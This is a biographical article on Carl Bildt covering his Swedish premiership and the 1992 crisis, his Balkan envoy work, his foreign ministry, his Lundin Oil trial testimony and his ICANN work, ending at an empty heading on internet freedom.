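# Carl Bildt: Swedish prime minister, Balkan envoy, foreign minister and commentator on technology and AI

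## Party leader and prime minister of Sweden, 1986–1994

Carl Bildt, born in Halmstad in 1949, is a Swedish politician and diplomat. He led the Moderate Party, Sweden's main centre-right party, for thirteen years and was prime minister from 1991 to 1994. He later served as an international envoy in the Balkans and as foreign minister, and he now comments on foreign policy and technology. His main offices are these:

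- 1979–2001: member of the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament
- 1986–1999: leader of the Moderate Party
- October 1991–October 1994: prime minister
- from June 1995: EU special envoy to the former Yugoslavia
- December 1995–June 1997: High Representative in Bosnia and Herzegovina, the official who oversees the civilian side of the peace agreement there
- 1999–2001: UN special envoy for the Balkans
- October 2006–October 2014: foreign minister
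- 2014–2016: chair of the Global Commission on Internet Governance
- from 2021: World Health Organization special envoy for the ACT Accelerator, a programme for access to COVID-19 vaccines, tests and treatments
- in 2026: co-chair of the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, and trustee of RAND, an American research organisation

### The Swedish background and Bildt's rise

The Riksdag has a single chamber of 349 seats, which parties share in proportion to their votes, and a party normally needs 4 percent of the vote to enter. A Swedish government can hold office without majority support as long as no majority votes against it. The Social Democrats, the party of the labour movement, took office in 1932 and governed almost continuously until 1976. They built an unusually large welfare state. *A Role Model for the Conduct of Fiscal Policy* (Flodén, 2012) shows that public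 spending, excluding interest payments, had reached 55 percent of GDP by 1980, far more than in any other country it compared. The Moderates, often called the Conservatives in English, wanted lower taxes and more private ownership.

Bildt entered politics through the student unions. In May 1968 he opposed the left-wing occupation of the Student Union building in Stockholm and co-founded a centre-right group that won the student elections there for several years. When the non-socialist parties formed a government in 1976, he ran the policy coordination office at the Ministry of Economic Affairs under Gösta Bohman, who also led the Moderates. Bildt won a Riksdag seat in 1979 but returned to government as a state secretary.

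He became known in the early 1980s as a combative debater on foreign affairs. He sat on the commission that investigated reported foreign submarine intrusions in the Stockholm archipelago in 1982, and he often clashed with Olof Palme, the Social Democratic prime minister. In August 1986, at 37, he succeeded Ulf Adelsohn as party leader.

### A minority government and its reforms

In September 1991 the Social Democrats suffered their biggest defeat since the 1920s. An early count in the Los Angeles Times' *Prime Minister Quits After Election Loss* gave Bildt's Moderates, the Liberals, the Centre Party and the Christian Democrats a combined 47.1 percent, and the two left-wing parties 42.7. New Democracy, a new populist party hostile to immigration, had 6.8 percent, so it could defeat a government of those four parties by voting with the left. The Christian Science Monitor's *Swedish Vote Is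 Seen As End of Era for Social Democracy* reported that the outgoing prime minister, Ingvar Carlsson, called the situation chaotic, while Bildt claimed "a clear mandate for change".

On 4 October 1991, Bildt became the first conservative prime minister in 61 years. Centre and Liberal politicians had led the non-socialist governments of 1976–1982. To pass a bill, Bildt needed the votes of either New Democracy or the Social Democrats. He disagreed with New Democracy over refugees. The war in Bosnia was driving growing numbers of them to Sweden, and his government kept a liberal policy towards them. He turned to the Social Democrats for support on the banks, the budget and Europe.

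Bildt (1991) named four tasks in *Regeringsförklaringen 1991*, the policy statement he read to the Riksdag: membership of the European Community, an end to economic stagnation, more choice in welfare services, and a cleaner environment. The state would continue to fund and supervise welfare services, but private firms and cooperatives could provide them alongside public bodies.

The clearest case was the school voucher reform of 1992, under which parents choose a school and public money follows the pupil, whether the school is independent or municipal. The government also stopped assigning pupils to schools by neighbourhood. ASCD's *Free Choice and Vouchers Transform Schools*, an article for American educators, describes Sweden as among the least likely countries for such a change.

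The government began to open the telecommunications and energy markets to new companies, and it tightened competition law, partly to match EU rules. The results were mixed. Flodén cites a 2005 official inquiry that could not establish a net gain in every deregulated market: a few producers often came to dominate, and prices often rose.

Bildt also promised to spread the ownership of state companies, and Wörlund (1995), in *The Swedish Parliamentary Election of September 1994*, confirms that sales took place. The government abolished the wage-earner funds, a 1983 Social Democratic scheme that used a tax on company profits to build up collective ownership of firms, and set aside money from them for research. Bildt had said that the wealth tax would go within a few years, but it was not abolished until 2007, according to Jonung (2026) in *Sweden's Relative Growth 1850-2020. A Drama in Three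 Acts*. In 1994 Bildt set up an IT Commission and exchanged emails with Bill Clinton, an early sign of his interest in the internet.

### The crisis of 1992

Most of the causes of the crisis were in place before Bildt took office. The Social Democrats had lifted the limits on bank lending in 1985, and borrowed money had then driven up commercial property prices. In May 1991 the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, tied the krona to the ECU, a basket of European currencies. To keep the exchange rate fixed, the bank had to raise interest rates whenever investors sold kronor, however weak the economy was. German interest rates were rising after reunification, and a Swedish tax reform had made borrowing more expensive by cutting the deduction for interest. Englund (2015) estimates in *The Swedish 1990s banking crisis* that commercial property lost 40 percent of its value in 1991 alone.

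Banks then began losing far more than the 0.2 to 0.6 percent of their loans that they lost in a normal year. Losses were running at 3.5 percent by the end of 1991 and at 7.5 percent in the last quarter of 1992, when they were about twice the banks' operating profits. Two of the six major banks, Första Sparbanken and the state-controlled Nordbanken, already needed new capital in the autumn of 1991.

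In September 1992 a currency crisis also hit Europe. On 9 September Gota Bank became insolvent and the government guaranteed all its debts. The same day, as investors sold kronor after Finland had floated its currency, the Riksbank raised its overnight rate to 75 percent. A week later it raised the rate to 500 percent. The rate applied to commercial banks borrowing overnight from the Riksbank (Library of Congress, 2022), and it made borrowing kronor in order to sell them extremely expensive.

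Bildt needed the opposition's help to convince investors that the budget was under control too. According to the Riksbank's *1992*, the government and the Social Democrats presented a joint package three days after the rise, and the bank cut the rate to 50 percent. It cut the rate to 24 percent after a second package, and to 11.5 percent later in the autumn.

In the first package, the coalition gave up part of its own programme. Flodén notes that much of the new revenue came from cancelling tax cuts, so the standard rate of value added tax stayed at 25 percent instead of falling to 22. With the second package, the parties tried to make Swedish goods cheaper abroad without changing the exchange rate, an approach called "internal devaluation". They cut employers' social contributions and the number of holidays, and raised value added tax.

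Between these steps, on 24 September, the government extended the Gota guarantee to the creditors of every bank. It protected lenders and depositors but not shareholders. The cost was still unknown, so foreign lenders had to trust that the Riksdag would pay. The agreement with the Social Democrats gave the guarantee the support of 95 percent of the votes in the Riksdag, and Englund recounts that the banks kept their access to foreign funding.

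After a short pause, investors resumed selling the krona in November, and on 19 November the Riksbank let it float. It fell 9 percent the next day and had fallen 20 percent by the end of the year.

The state then moved the bad loans of Nordbanken, which it owned, into a separate company, Securum, which delayed most property sales until the market had begun to recover. Of the 66 billion kronor the state paid out, Englund counts only about 3 billion as going to the banks' former owners. He reports one estimate of the final cost as 2.1 percent of 1997 GDP and another, using a later closing date and a different method, as 1.5 percent of 1991 GDP.

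The damage to the rest of the economy was far greater. GDP fell in 1991, 1992 and 1993 before growing by close to 4 percent in 1994. By Flodén's figures, unemployment rose from 2.1 percent in 1990 to 6.6 percent in 1992 and 11 percent in 1993, when the public deficit peaked at 13 percent of GDP.

The case for holding Bildt responsible is strongest on the defence of the krona, which his government backed to the end. High interest rates pushed borrowers into default and deepened the banks' losses. But Englund also points to a benefit of delaying the float. Between August and November 1992, borrowers repaid 73 billion kronor of foreign-currency loans that the float would have made more expensive. He leaves open whether an earlier devaluation would have gone any better, given Sweden's poor record on inflation at the time.

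### Into the EU, and Russian troops out of the Baltic states

Carlsson's government changed course on joining what became the EU, announcing the shift in an emergency economic package in the autumn of 1990 and applying in the summer of 1991. Bildt had long argued for membership. In his opening statement he set a target of entry in 1995 and accepted in advance that Sweden would have to take part in all the Community's work. He kept the policy of military non-alignment. His government completed the negotiations, and he signed the accession treaty at the Corfu summit in June 1994.

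The parties scheduled the referendum for two months after the September election, which kept the question out of the election campaign. By the time Swedes voted on 13 November, Carlsson was prime minister again. They approved EU membership by 52.3 percent to 46.8, and Sweden joined on 1 January 1995. Wörlund gives part of the credit to Carlsson, who kept his reluctant party organisation out of the referendum campaign and included known opponents of membership in his cabinet. Social Democratic voters split roughly in half. Flodén thinks the economic crisis probably tilted opinion towards joining.

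Bildt also shares credit for the withdrawal of Russian troops from Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which had regained their independence in August 1991. About 130,000 Soviet troops were still there at the end of that year, according to *Case Study* (Beyrle, 1996), a history written at the US National War College. The Moscow Times' *Leaving the Baltic States* reports that Soviet commanders wanted to keep some troops and bases there until at least 2000. Bildt treated Russia's conduct towards its three small neighbours as the test of whether it accepted international norms.

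Russian troops left Lithuania first. Moscow threatened to miss the deadline of 31 August 1993, but Sweden and other European countries backed the Lithuanians, Washington warned that aid was at risk, and the troops left on time. Latvia was harder because of Skrunda, a radar station that gave Russia early warning of missile attack. In January 1994 Clinton proposed a compromise to the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, under which Russia could operate the station for four more years and then have eighteen months to dismantle it. Many Latvian politicians suspected that the great powers were making a deal without them, so Swedish and German diplomats joined the White House talks when Latvia's party leaders came to Washington. Sweden and the United States also offered money for the dismantling. In July Clinton took a proposal from Estonia's president, Lennart Meri, to Yeltsin. The last regular Russian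 units left Latvia and Estonia by the end of August 1994.

Bildt (2006) stressed high-level diplomacy between Stockholm and Washington on his blog. Beyrle gives Clinton the main role and Sweden that of a trusted supporter, but he relies heavily on American and Baltic participants, so he may understate what Stockholm did in private. Eyal, in *Russia behaves but for how long*, credits Western pressure as a whole. Bildt's government helped make the settlement acceptable in Riga, but the offers that persuaded Yeltsin came through Clinton.

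### Defeat in 1994

In the September 1994 election, the Moderates rose from 21.9 to 22.4 percent of the vote but lost power because support for their coalition partners fell. The Christian Democrats dropped from 7.1 to 4.1 percent, just above the threshold for seats in the Riksdag, and the four governing parties together won only 41.4 percent. The Social Democrats rose from 37.7 to 45.3 percent. New Democracy, whose leader had announced his departure in February, fell to 1.2 percent and lost its seats.

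Wörlund attributes the government's defeat to the recession, with its unemployment, deficits and debt. He argues that the Moderates avoided electoral damage because the coalition's division of work gave them the ministries that mattered most to their own voters, including defence, justice and education. They could show results there, while the smaller parties were hard for voters to notice. The Centre Party was also in a dispute over the planned bridge to Denmark, and its leader, Olof Johansson, resigned as environment minister three months before the election, when the government was about to approve it. The four parties offered voters no common platform for the next term.

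### The reforms and Sweden's later growth

Bildt's defenders hold that his government laid the ground for the strong growth that followed, and the timing gives them some support. Jonung finds that Swedish GDP per head declined from 1950 relative to the average of fifteen similar countries, fell below that average in the 1980s and began to recover in the late 1990s, but had still not caught up by 2020. The causes he lists include competition in telecommunications and the sale of state companies, but he gives most weight to the deregulation of finance in 1985 and 1989, under the Social Democrats. He also cites the floating krona, which Bildt's government had tried to prevent. Because he matches periods of policy with periods of growth, he cannot isolate the effect of any one reform.

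The exchange rate better explains the first years of the recovery. According to Flodén, relative unit labour costs in manufacturing fell by more than 30 percent in the year after the float, helped by rising productivity. Industry made up less than 15 percent of the economy but produced more than half of the growth in 1994. The French Treasury's *Lessons for today from Sweden's crisis in the 1990s* (2012) also credits the cheap krona and a boom in world trade with starting the recovery, and the decision to reform many sectors at once with helping to sustain it.

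Sweden repaired its public finances mostly after Bildt left office. His government's measures amounted to 1.8 percent of GDP in 1993 and 0.8 percent in 1994, according to figures cited by Flodén, and the deficit still grew in 1993. The Social Democrats' programme of 1995–1997 amounted to 7 percent of GDP. Whether that programme helped growth is disputed. Erixon argues in *Can fiscal austerity be expansionary in present Europe* that it delayed the recovery.

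Credit for the reforms is difficult to divide by party. Calmfors, in *Sweden*, finds that most of the reforms of these decades rested on broad political consensus. The parties began talks on a new pension system in 1991 and reached an agreement in 1994. Bildt's government appointed a commission under the economist Assar Lindbeck in December 1992, and later governments carried out many of its 113 proposals. The school reforms and privatisations were more clearly the coalition's own, but there is little evidence that they affected growth.

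Critics on the left judge the government by what happened to people during its term. In 1993, with unemployment at 11 percent, it cut unemployment benefit from 90 to 80 percent of previous pay and added a five-day wait. Defenders can fairly reply that the slump had older causes, but that does not answer the complaint about who bore the cost. On schools, critics argue that free choice favours well-informed families and sorts pupils by background. National growth figures cannot settle that argument, and they offer little support for the voucher reform, because children who started school in 1992 were still pupils when the recovery began.

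## Balkan envoy and foreign minister, 1995–2014

### Envoy to the former Yugoslavia

Bildt remained leader of the Moderate Party after the 1994 defeat, and in June 1995 the EU also made him its special envoy to the former Yugoslavia. The war in Bosnia was in its fourth year, and Bosnian Serb forces held most of the country. Radovan Karadžić was their political leader, Ratko Mladić was their general, and Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, backed them. UN peacekeepers guarded several "safe areas" where Bosnian Serb forces had surrounded Bosniaks, or Bosnian Muslims.

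As prime minister in 1993, Bildt opposed military intervention in the Bosnian war and criticised Margaret Thatcher, the former British prime minister, for urging NATO to act against the Bosnian Serbs. The Sunday Times called him and other European leaders "robotic political pygmies". His critics gained a strong argument in August and September 1995, when NATO bombed Bosnian Serb positions while Croatian and Bosnian government troops retook territory. Within weeks the Serb side was negotiating a settlement. Bildt's defenders can answer that the bombing came with an American peace initiative, and that outside powers had had no agreed plan since the spring of 1993.

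The most serious criticism of Bildt concerns Srebrenica, a safe area in eastern Bosnia where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 8,000 Bosniak men and boys in July 1995. The New York Times accused him of a nonchalant attitude to the massacre. It also wrote that he had a reputation for taking Bosnian Serb claims of good behaviour at face value and overlooking evidence of atrocities.

According to FAMA Collection's *BSA Offensive on the Safe Zone*, Bildt met Milošević and Mladić in Belgrade on 7 July 1995 and urged the Bosnian Serbs to hold back to give political talks a chance. The United Nations' *Srebrenica Report* (1999) dates the first attack on a UN observation post at Srebrenica to 6 July. The Dutch commander in the town was reporting that Serb forces were shelling civilian areas and openly attacking UN positions.

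Mladić had probably not yet decided to take the town. Documents published by the National Security Archive, an American research group, indicate that his orders of 2 July aimed only at "squeezing" the enclave, and that the decision to overrun it came by 9 July, after the attackers had met almost no resistance. Srebrenica fell on 11 July. At a conference in The Hague that Bildt also attended, the Jordanian diplomat Zeid Ra'ad al Hussein explained that prosecutors at Mladić's trial placed the first decisions to murder the men on that night. The conference transcript, *International Decision Making in the Age of Genocide* (2015), also cites a judgment against another Bosnian Serb general, which found that a murder plan existed by the next morning.

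So on 7 July Bildt cannot have overlooked a plan for mass murder, but he can be faulted for relying on an appeal to a general whose troops were already attacking. He met Mladić again soon after Srebrenica fell. As the United Nations recounts, Mladić's forces shot and buried thousands of men within days, while foreign negotiators were still asking for access to them. Many others made the same misjudgement. Zeid, who had worked for the UN in the region, told the conference that the people of Srebrenica had known what was coming, while the internationals were "surprised and shocked" despite years of dealing with all sides.

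Bildt published his account of the negotiations, *Peace Journey*, in 1998. At the Hague conference, he blamed governments and criticised their "unserious, pretend policy". The U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum's conference report (2015) largely agrees, attributing the international failure mainly to the major powers' inability to agree on a strategy and carry it out. That explains why Bildt had so little to bargain with, but it does not address the criticism of how he judged Mladić.

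### High Representative in Bosnia

In November 1995 Bildt co-chaired the peace conference in Dayton, Ohio, where the American diplomat Richard Holbrooke led the negotiations. The Dayton agreement kept Bosnia as a single state with two largely self-governing parts, the Bosniak-Croat Federation and the Serb-run Republika Srpska. *Annex 1A*, on the website of the Office of the High Representative (OHR), provides for a NATO-led force, IFOR, to carry out the agreement's military provisions. Bildt became the first High Representative on 14 December.

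His mandate was broad but weak. OHR's *Annex 10* directs the High Representative to monitor the settlement, coordinate the civilian agencies while respecting their autonomy, help resolve disputes, and report to the UN and to governments. He has no authority over IFOR and may not interfere in its operations. Article V makes him the final authority in Bosnia on interpreting the civilian provisions, but the annex does not mention imposing laws or dismissing officials. In his 1996 article *Implementing the civilian tasks of the Bosnian Peace Agreement*, Bildt describes setting up the office almost from scratch and then finding that progress depended on the former warring parties.

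Karadžić was still president of Republika Srpska, although the UN war crimes tribunal in The Hague had indicted him twice in 1995 and the Dayton agreement barred him from public office. Bildt could not dismiss him or order IFOR to arrest him.

In May 1996 Karadžić sacked the Bosnian Serb prime minister, Rajko Kasagić, and put a hard-line deputy, Biljana Plavšić, in charge of relations with foreign governments. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bosnian Serb Leader Defies West, Holds Power* (1996) concluded that Karadžić had outmanoeuvred Bildt, but Bildt's spokesman, Colum Murphy, told The Independent that it was "the beginning of the end" of Karadžić's influence.

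At the end of June, G7 leaders demanded that Karadžić leave political office. On 30 June, Bildt (1996) announced in *Statement by the High Representative, Carl Bildt on replacing Mr. Karadzic* that Karadžić had unconditionally handed the president's functions to Plavšić. Bildt's own office had drafted the document that Karadžić signed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bildt Got What He Asked for From Karadzic*, the document was so narrow that Karadžić could keep the title of president and the leadership of his party, and it did not mention the tribunal. Plavšić correctly told reporters that he had not resigned and that the transfer was temporary.

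Murphy explained that Bildt had learned to negotiate with Karadžić in small steps. The Serbian Digest cites a Washington Post report that Bildt had agreed on 26 June to let Karadžić remain party leader, which undercuts the claim that there were no conditions. Bildt dismissed the question of the title, saying on 2 July that people could call themselves "Donald Duck or the Emperor of China" as long as there was no substance to it, according to SENSE, a news archive on the tribunal.

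Bildt's deputy, Michael Steiner, could only ask the United States and other countries to consider punitive measures. The US government sent Holbrooke, who on 19 July secured Karadžić's departure from his party posts as well. According to Human Rights Watch's *The Failure to Arrest Radovan Karadzic*, Holbrooke made the deal with Milošević and two leading Bosnian Serbs. Karadžić arrived in The Hague only after his arrest in 2008.

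Carlos Westendorp of Spain succeeded Bildt in June 1997. In December the Peace Implementation Council, the group of governments that oversees the agreement, met in Bonn. Peace Accords Matrix's *Verification/Monitoring Mechanism* reports that the meeting gave the High Representative the power to impose legislation and sack officials who obstructed the peace. Westendorp imposed a citizenship law on 16 December. He was also going to design the country's licence plates, on which Croat, Serb and Muslim officials had failed to agree, according to The Independent.

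In OHR's *Statement to the Media* (1997), Westendorp welcomed support for a stronger interpretation of Article V, which had not changed since Bildt's term. A bolder High Representative might therefore have claimed such powers in 1996. But he would have needed governments to back him, and they moved towards a harder line only at a meeting on 30 May 1997, shortly before Bildt left. By the time of the Bonn meeting, two years of obstruction had strengthened the case for stronger powers. OHR's *PIC* (1997), the summary of that meeting, lists failures ranging from the lack of a common flag and passport to property laws that stopped refugees from going home. It also thanks Bildt for his "outstanding performance".

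By 2004 the office had used its new powers to dismiss 139 officials, and critics objected that those dismissed often had no hearing and no right of appeal. Paddy Ashdown, one of Bildt's successors, said the powers "ought to make any liberal blush".

Bildt returned to the Balkans as UN special envoy from 1999 to 2001, after NATO's war with Serbia over Kosovo. Bo Lundgren replaced him as leader of Sweden's Moderate Party in 1999.

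### Foreign minister: from Kosovo to Georgia

Fredrik Reinfeldt, who led the Moderates to victory in 2006, surprised many by making Bildt foreign minister, because the two men had not got on. At first critics thought Bildt too friendly to Russia and too willing to accept its influence in Europe. His business interests added to their suspicion. Since 2002 he had sat on the board of Vostok Nafta, an investment company whose main holding was shares in Gazprom, the Russian state-controlled gas company. He left the board when he took office and, under public scrutiny, sold his holdings in Vostok Nafta.

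On 17 February 2008 Kosovo declared independence from Serbia without the UN Security Council's agreement. Sweden recognised the new state on 4 March, and four days later Bildt became the first foreign minister to make an official visit there. Russia rejected Kosovo's independence and later cited it as a precedent.

In August 2008 Russia went to war with Georgia over South Ossetia, a breakaway region where many residents held Russian passports. Moscow said it was protecting its citizens. Bildt wrote on his blog that this reasoning resembled Hitler's grounds for annexing the Sudetenland, the German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, in 1938. He called South Ossetian independence "a joke" and predicted that only a "miserable" group of countries would support it.

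The second prediction was correct. Russia recognised South Ossetia that month, and only a handful of states followed. Bildt's comparison with 1938 concerned Russia's justification for the war, and later events support it. Russia claimed to be protecting Russians and Russian speakers when it seized Crimea in 2014, and it gave the protection of people in eastern Ukraine as a reason for its full-scale invasion in 2022. The comparison fits the war itself less well. An EU-commissioned inquiry found in 2009 that open hostilities had begun with a Georgian attack on South Ossetia's main town, though it also judged that much of Russia's response went far beyond reasonable defence. Russia also did not annex South Ossetia.

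### The Eastern Partnership and Ukraine

In 2008 Bildt and Radosław Sikorski, Poland's foreign minister, proposed the Eastern Partnership, the EU's programme for closer ties with Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine. Under its main instrument, the association agreement, a country would adopt many EU rules on trade and government in return for access to the EU market. The programme also offered the prospect of easier travel, but promised neither EU membership nor military protection.

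The EU launched the programme in May 2009. Sweden held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU in the second half of that year, so Bildt chaired the meetings of EU foreign ministers. Many expected him to become the EU's first foreign policy chief under its new treaty, but the post went to Catherine Ashton of Britain.

The programme came into conflict with Russia over Ukraine, which Russia wanted in its own customs union. Members of a customs union share one external tariff, so Ukraine could not join and also have a separate free-trade agreement with the EU. In November 2013 Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, declined to sign the association agreement. Mass protests followed, and in February 2014 he fled to Russia. Russian troops then took control of Crimea.

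On 15 March, the day before the referendum that Russia used to justify annexing Crimea, Bildt told Swedish radio that the vote was illegal and "invalid, no matter which way people vote". Later that month, 100 states backed a UN General Assembly resolution declaring the referendum invalid.

By now critics in Sweden were accusing Bildt of being too harsh on Russia. Stefan Hedlund, a professor at Uppsala University, called his rhetoric "extremely destructive" and argued that only dialogue with Moscow could bring progress. Bildt had also compared Yanukovych to Vidkun Quisling, who headed Norway's government under German occupation, because Yanukovych was on foreign soil asking a foreign army to give him back his country. Torsten Kälvemark pointed out in the newspaper Aftonbladet that this had the history backwards, since Quisling was in Norway during the war and the lawful king was abroad, hoping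 to return with British help.

Others accused Bildt of playing down the role of Svoboda, a far-right party with ministers in the new government in Kyiv. On the radio, he refused to describe the party and said he did not want to play along with Russian propaganda. His answer was evasive, but he was right that Svoboda did not define the new Ukraine. In the parliamentary election that October, it won less than 5 percent of the vote, too little for party-list seats.

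Later events have supported Bildt more than the critics who wanted a softer tone. Russia kept Crimea, backed an armed uprising in eastern Ukraine from the spring of 2014, and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. The Eastern Partnership is harder to defend as a strategy, because it called for governments to make a choice that Russia was prepared to punish, without giving them any means of defence. Bildt's defenders can reply that Ukrainians themselves wanted the agreement, which their new government signed in 2014, and that Russia alone chose to use force. The Swedish Defence Research Agency reported in 2015 that Russian state-controlled media had regularly smeared Bildt, and attributed this to his role in the Eastern Partnership.

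### Arms for Saudi Arabia

Bildt was less concerned with principle on Saudi Arabia. In 2012 he said he saw no problem with exporting Swedish weapons there, and asked whether the world would be any better if the Saudis bought French ones instead. He may have been right that the Saudis would buy elsewhere, but the same argument would justify selling almost any weapon that a competitor also makes.

The argument resumed after he left office in October 2014. His Social Democratic successor, Margot Wallström, publicly criticised the flogging of the Saudi blogger Raif Badawi. Bildt accused her of damaging relations with Saudi Arabia. He had made internet freedom part of Swedish foreign policy, so his critics could fairly ask why a blogger's punishment should matter less than relations with the state that ordered it.

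### Lundin Oil and the Sudan trial

Bildt's seat on the board of Lundin Oil, a Swedish company, has had the longest-lasting consequences. He joined in 2000, while still the UN's envoy to the Balkans, according to *Report 71* (2026) by Civil Rights Defenders, a human rights group that monitored the later trial. Bryant, in The Guardian, gives the year as 2001. Bildt left the board when he became foreign minister in 2006.

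Lundin had begun exploring for oil in 1997 in Block 5A, a concession of about 30,000 square kilometres in what was then southern Sudan, during a civil war. The Swedish Prosecution Authority began an investigation in 2010 and in November 2021 charged two company representatives, Ian Lundin and Alexandre Schneiter, with complicity in grave war crimes between 1999 and 2003. In Åklagarmyndigheten's *Prosecution for complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan*, the prosecutors set out their case in these steps:

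- A local peace agreement gave southern forces, and not the Sudanese army, responsibility for security in the area.
- The army entered Block 5A in May 1999, after the company had found oil there.
- The company then asked the government to make the army responsible for its security, which meant that the army would have to take control of the area by force.
- The army and an allied militia bombed and shot civilians and burned whole villages.
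- The accused understood that the forces were waging war unlawfully, or were indifferent to it.

The prosecutors also asked the court, when they filed the indictment, to confiscate about 1.39 billion kronor from the company, now called Orrön Energy. The company reported in August 2023 that the prosecutors had raised the claim to about 2.38 billion kronor. Both men deny the charges.

Bildt is a witness in the case. Prosecutors questioned him in 2015 and called him to testify about what the company's leadership knew, but have not charged him. The Justice Info article *Carl Bildt* states that he is not accused of any crime.

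Bildt gave evidence under oath at Stockholm District Court on 15 January 2026. Prosecutors read out records of attacks from the company's security logs, and he repeatedly answered that he did not remember them or that nobody had told him. He used "our area" to mean a road, the drilling site at Thar Jath and the surroundings of two towns, Rubkona and Bentiu, an area much smaller than the concession. He dismissed reports of bombing elsewhere in Block 5A because, he said, the company had no staff there and could not check what had happened.

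Two sets of emails complicated this account. In June 2001 Bildt had warned the company's management that it must not appear to defend the Sudanese government, whose "indiscriminate bombings" of populated areas "must be condemned". In court he said those attacks took place very far from the company's operations. The emails show that he knew how the government was fighting the war, but not that he knew of attacks inside Block 5A. In one, he wrote that he had not heard of problems in the oil areas.

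In the other exchange, Bildt had told a campaigner from PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, that reports of oil "exacerbating the conflict" were right. On the witness stand, he rejected the same claim from a UN investigator and argued that oil had made peace more likely because both sides wanted the revenue. When a lawyer for the plaintiffs showed him the email, he called it very well worded and said that water had mattered more. He also recalled that nobody he met on a 2002 visit to the region had asked the company to leave, although he wrote in a memo at the time that some southern representatives wanted it to suspend operations.

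The trial opened in September 2023 and is the longest in Swedish history, according to Africanews' *Swedish court to rule in December on oil execs accused in Sudan* (2026). Hearings ended on 28 May 2026. The court had planned to give judgment on 3 December, but on 30 October it moved the date to 17 February 2027 because it was still drafting the text, according to Stockholms tingsrätt's notice *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan* (2026). Per E Samuelson, one of the defence lawyers, told Johansson that anything but a full acquittal would be unthinkable (*Advokaterna om uppskjuten dom*, 2026). The court will decide whether the two executives are guilty and whether the company must pay. It may comment on what the board knew, but it cannot convict Bildt, who is not a defendant.

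## Internet governance, from the 1994 IT Commission to "One Internet"

### An email and an IT Commission

Bildt's public work on the internet began while he was prime minister. On 4 February 1994 he emailed Bill Clinton, who answered the next day, in the first publicly known exchange of emails between two heads of government. Bildt explained that he was testing the connection, congratulated Clinton on ending the trade embargo on Vietnam, and offered to ask the Vietnamese about missing American soldiers. He added that Sweden, as a leader in telecommunications, should be among the first to use the internet for political contacts. In *Electronic Mail Message to Prime Minister Carl Bildt of Sweden*, Clinton called the exchange "an important step toward building a global information superhighway". The National Museum of American Diplomacy's *First E-mails between Heads of Government* records that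 the Swedish embassy gave the Americans framed, signed printouts of the emails in 2013.

On 17 March 1994 Bildt's government appointed an IT Commission, according to the Swedish IT Commission's *Changing Times, Changing Conditions* (1998). Bildt chaired it, and six of its nineteen members were ministers. Bildt recalled in *Tal på Ingenjörsvetenskapsakademien* (1998) that the commission worked from a goal he had recently announced, that Sweden should be among the world's leaders in every use of IT by 2010. Per Unckel, the education minister, argued in *Informationsteknologin kräver avregleringar* ("Information technology requires deregulation") that there were good reasons to aim so high.

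The commission's report, "Wings to Human Ability", singled out education and schools for IT projects. The new Knowledge Foundation received a billion kronor for such projects, mainly in schools, according to Internetmuseum's *Swedish government forms the IT Commission*. Bildt lost office that October and had little time to do more. The Social Democrats kept the idea and appointed a second commission in January 1995, followed by two more. They also got a national IT strategy through the Riksdag in 1996. The government's 1998 report, *Informationssamhället inför 2000-talet*, follows up on that strategy.

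Hall (2004), a critic of Swedish IT policy, dates its official beginning to Bildt's commission. He objects that its language presented the "knowledge society" as the work of abstract forces rather than people. Peter Seipel, a law professor and a member from the start, was more sympathetic but had practical complaints. He wrote in the members' closing book, which also contains Ilshammar's *Vi behöver nya vingar!* (2003), that the commissions had to compete with the ordinary ministries for attention and money. He added that members who expected ministers to act on their advice at once were disappointed.

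Sweden reached the 2010 goal by one common measure when the World Economic Forum ranked it first in the world that year for readiness to use IT. Bildt can claim to have set the direction early, but later governments did most of the work, paying for broadband and giving tax relief on home computers.

### ICANN and the ordinary user

In January 2001 ICANN, the American non-profit corporation that coordinates domain names and internet addresses, announced that Bildt would lead a study of how individual users should take part in its decisions (ICANN 2001). Its original bylaws reserved nine of the 19 board seats for directors chosen by users, but the founding directors were slow to give up those seats. In 2000 users elected five directors in online regional votes, while four founding directors, whom critics called "board squatters", kept the other four seats.

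Bildt's nine-member committee spent eight months on the question, held or joined 16 public events and read more than a thousand comments. The At-Large Study Committee's *Final Report on ICANN At-Large Membership* (2001) proposed a compromise:

- Users would elect six of the 19 directors, one from each of six world regions.
- Only individuals who held a domain name and paid a membership fee could vote.
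- Anyone could join the discussions of a new users' organisation within ICANN.
- The board would need a supermajority to change these arrangements later.

The committee restricted the vote to domain holders because it found no safe way to run an election among everyone with an email address. Fraud was easy, one country's users could capture a seat, and checking identities by post might have ruined ICANN financially. Domain holders were easier to identify and had a direct interest in the system. But most internet users did not own a domain name, and the committee acknowledged complaints that the electorate was too narrow.

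The committee also considered, without being asked, whether to hand ICANN's tasks to an intergovernmental organisation. It rejected the idea. Governments could have supplied legitimacy and some public participation, but the committee doubted that they could bring together the engineers who write the standards, the companies that run the address system and the people who use it. Bildt made much the same argument fifteen years later.

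Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, complained that ICANN had appointed opponents of user representation and some neutrals to the committee, but nobody on record in favour of it. Bildt replied that most members were newcomers who could take a fresh look, and that the bylaws were "not the 10 Commandments", as Wagner reported in *ALSC Chair Defends ICANN Report* (2001). His reply only partly answered the objection, because the committee could still lack a member prepared to argue the users' side.

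The board never adopted the central proposal. In November 2001 it accepted the report only "as a basis for further discussion", according to ICANN's *At Large Study Committee Report* (2001). In March 2002 the board called for a membership built from local user groups, and Bildt welcomed the decision in a press release copied to the Politech mailing list. The board then moved towards an advisory committee without votes. The campaigner Jamie Love dismissed the committee as "a volunteer focus group" for ICANN's staff, in Internet News' *Directors Approve Lynn Reform*. In January 2003 the directors themselves picked its first ten members, as ICANN's *Interim At-Large Advisory Committee* (2003) shows. Since 2010 the user groups have chosen one voting director, instead of the six that Bildt's committee wanted.

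### Internet freedom and Swedish surveillance

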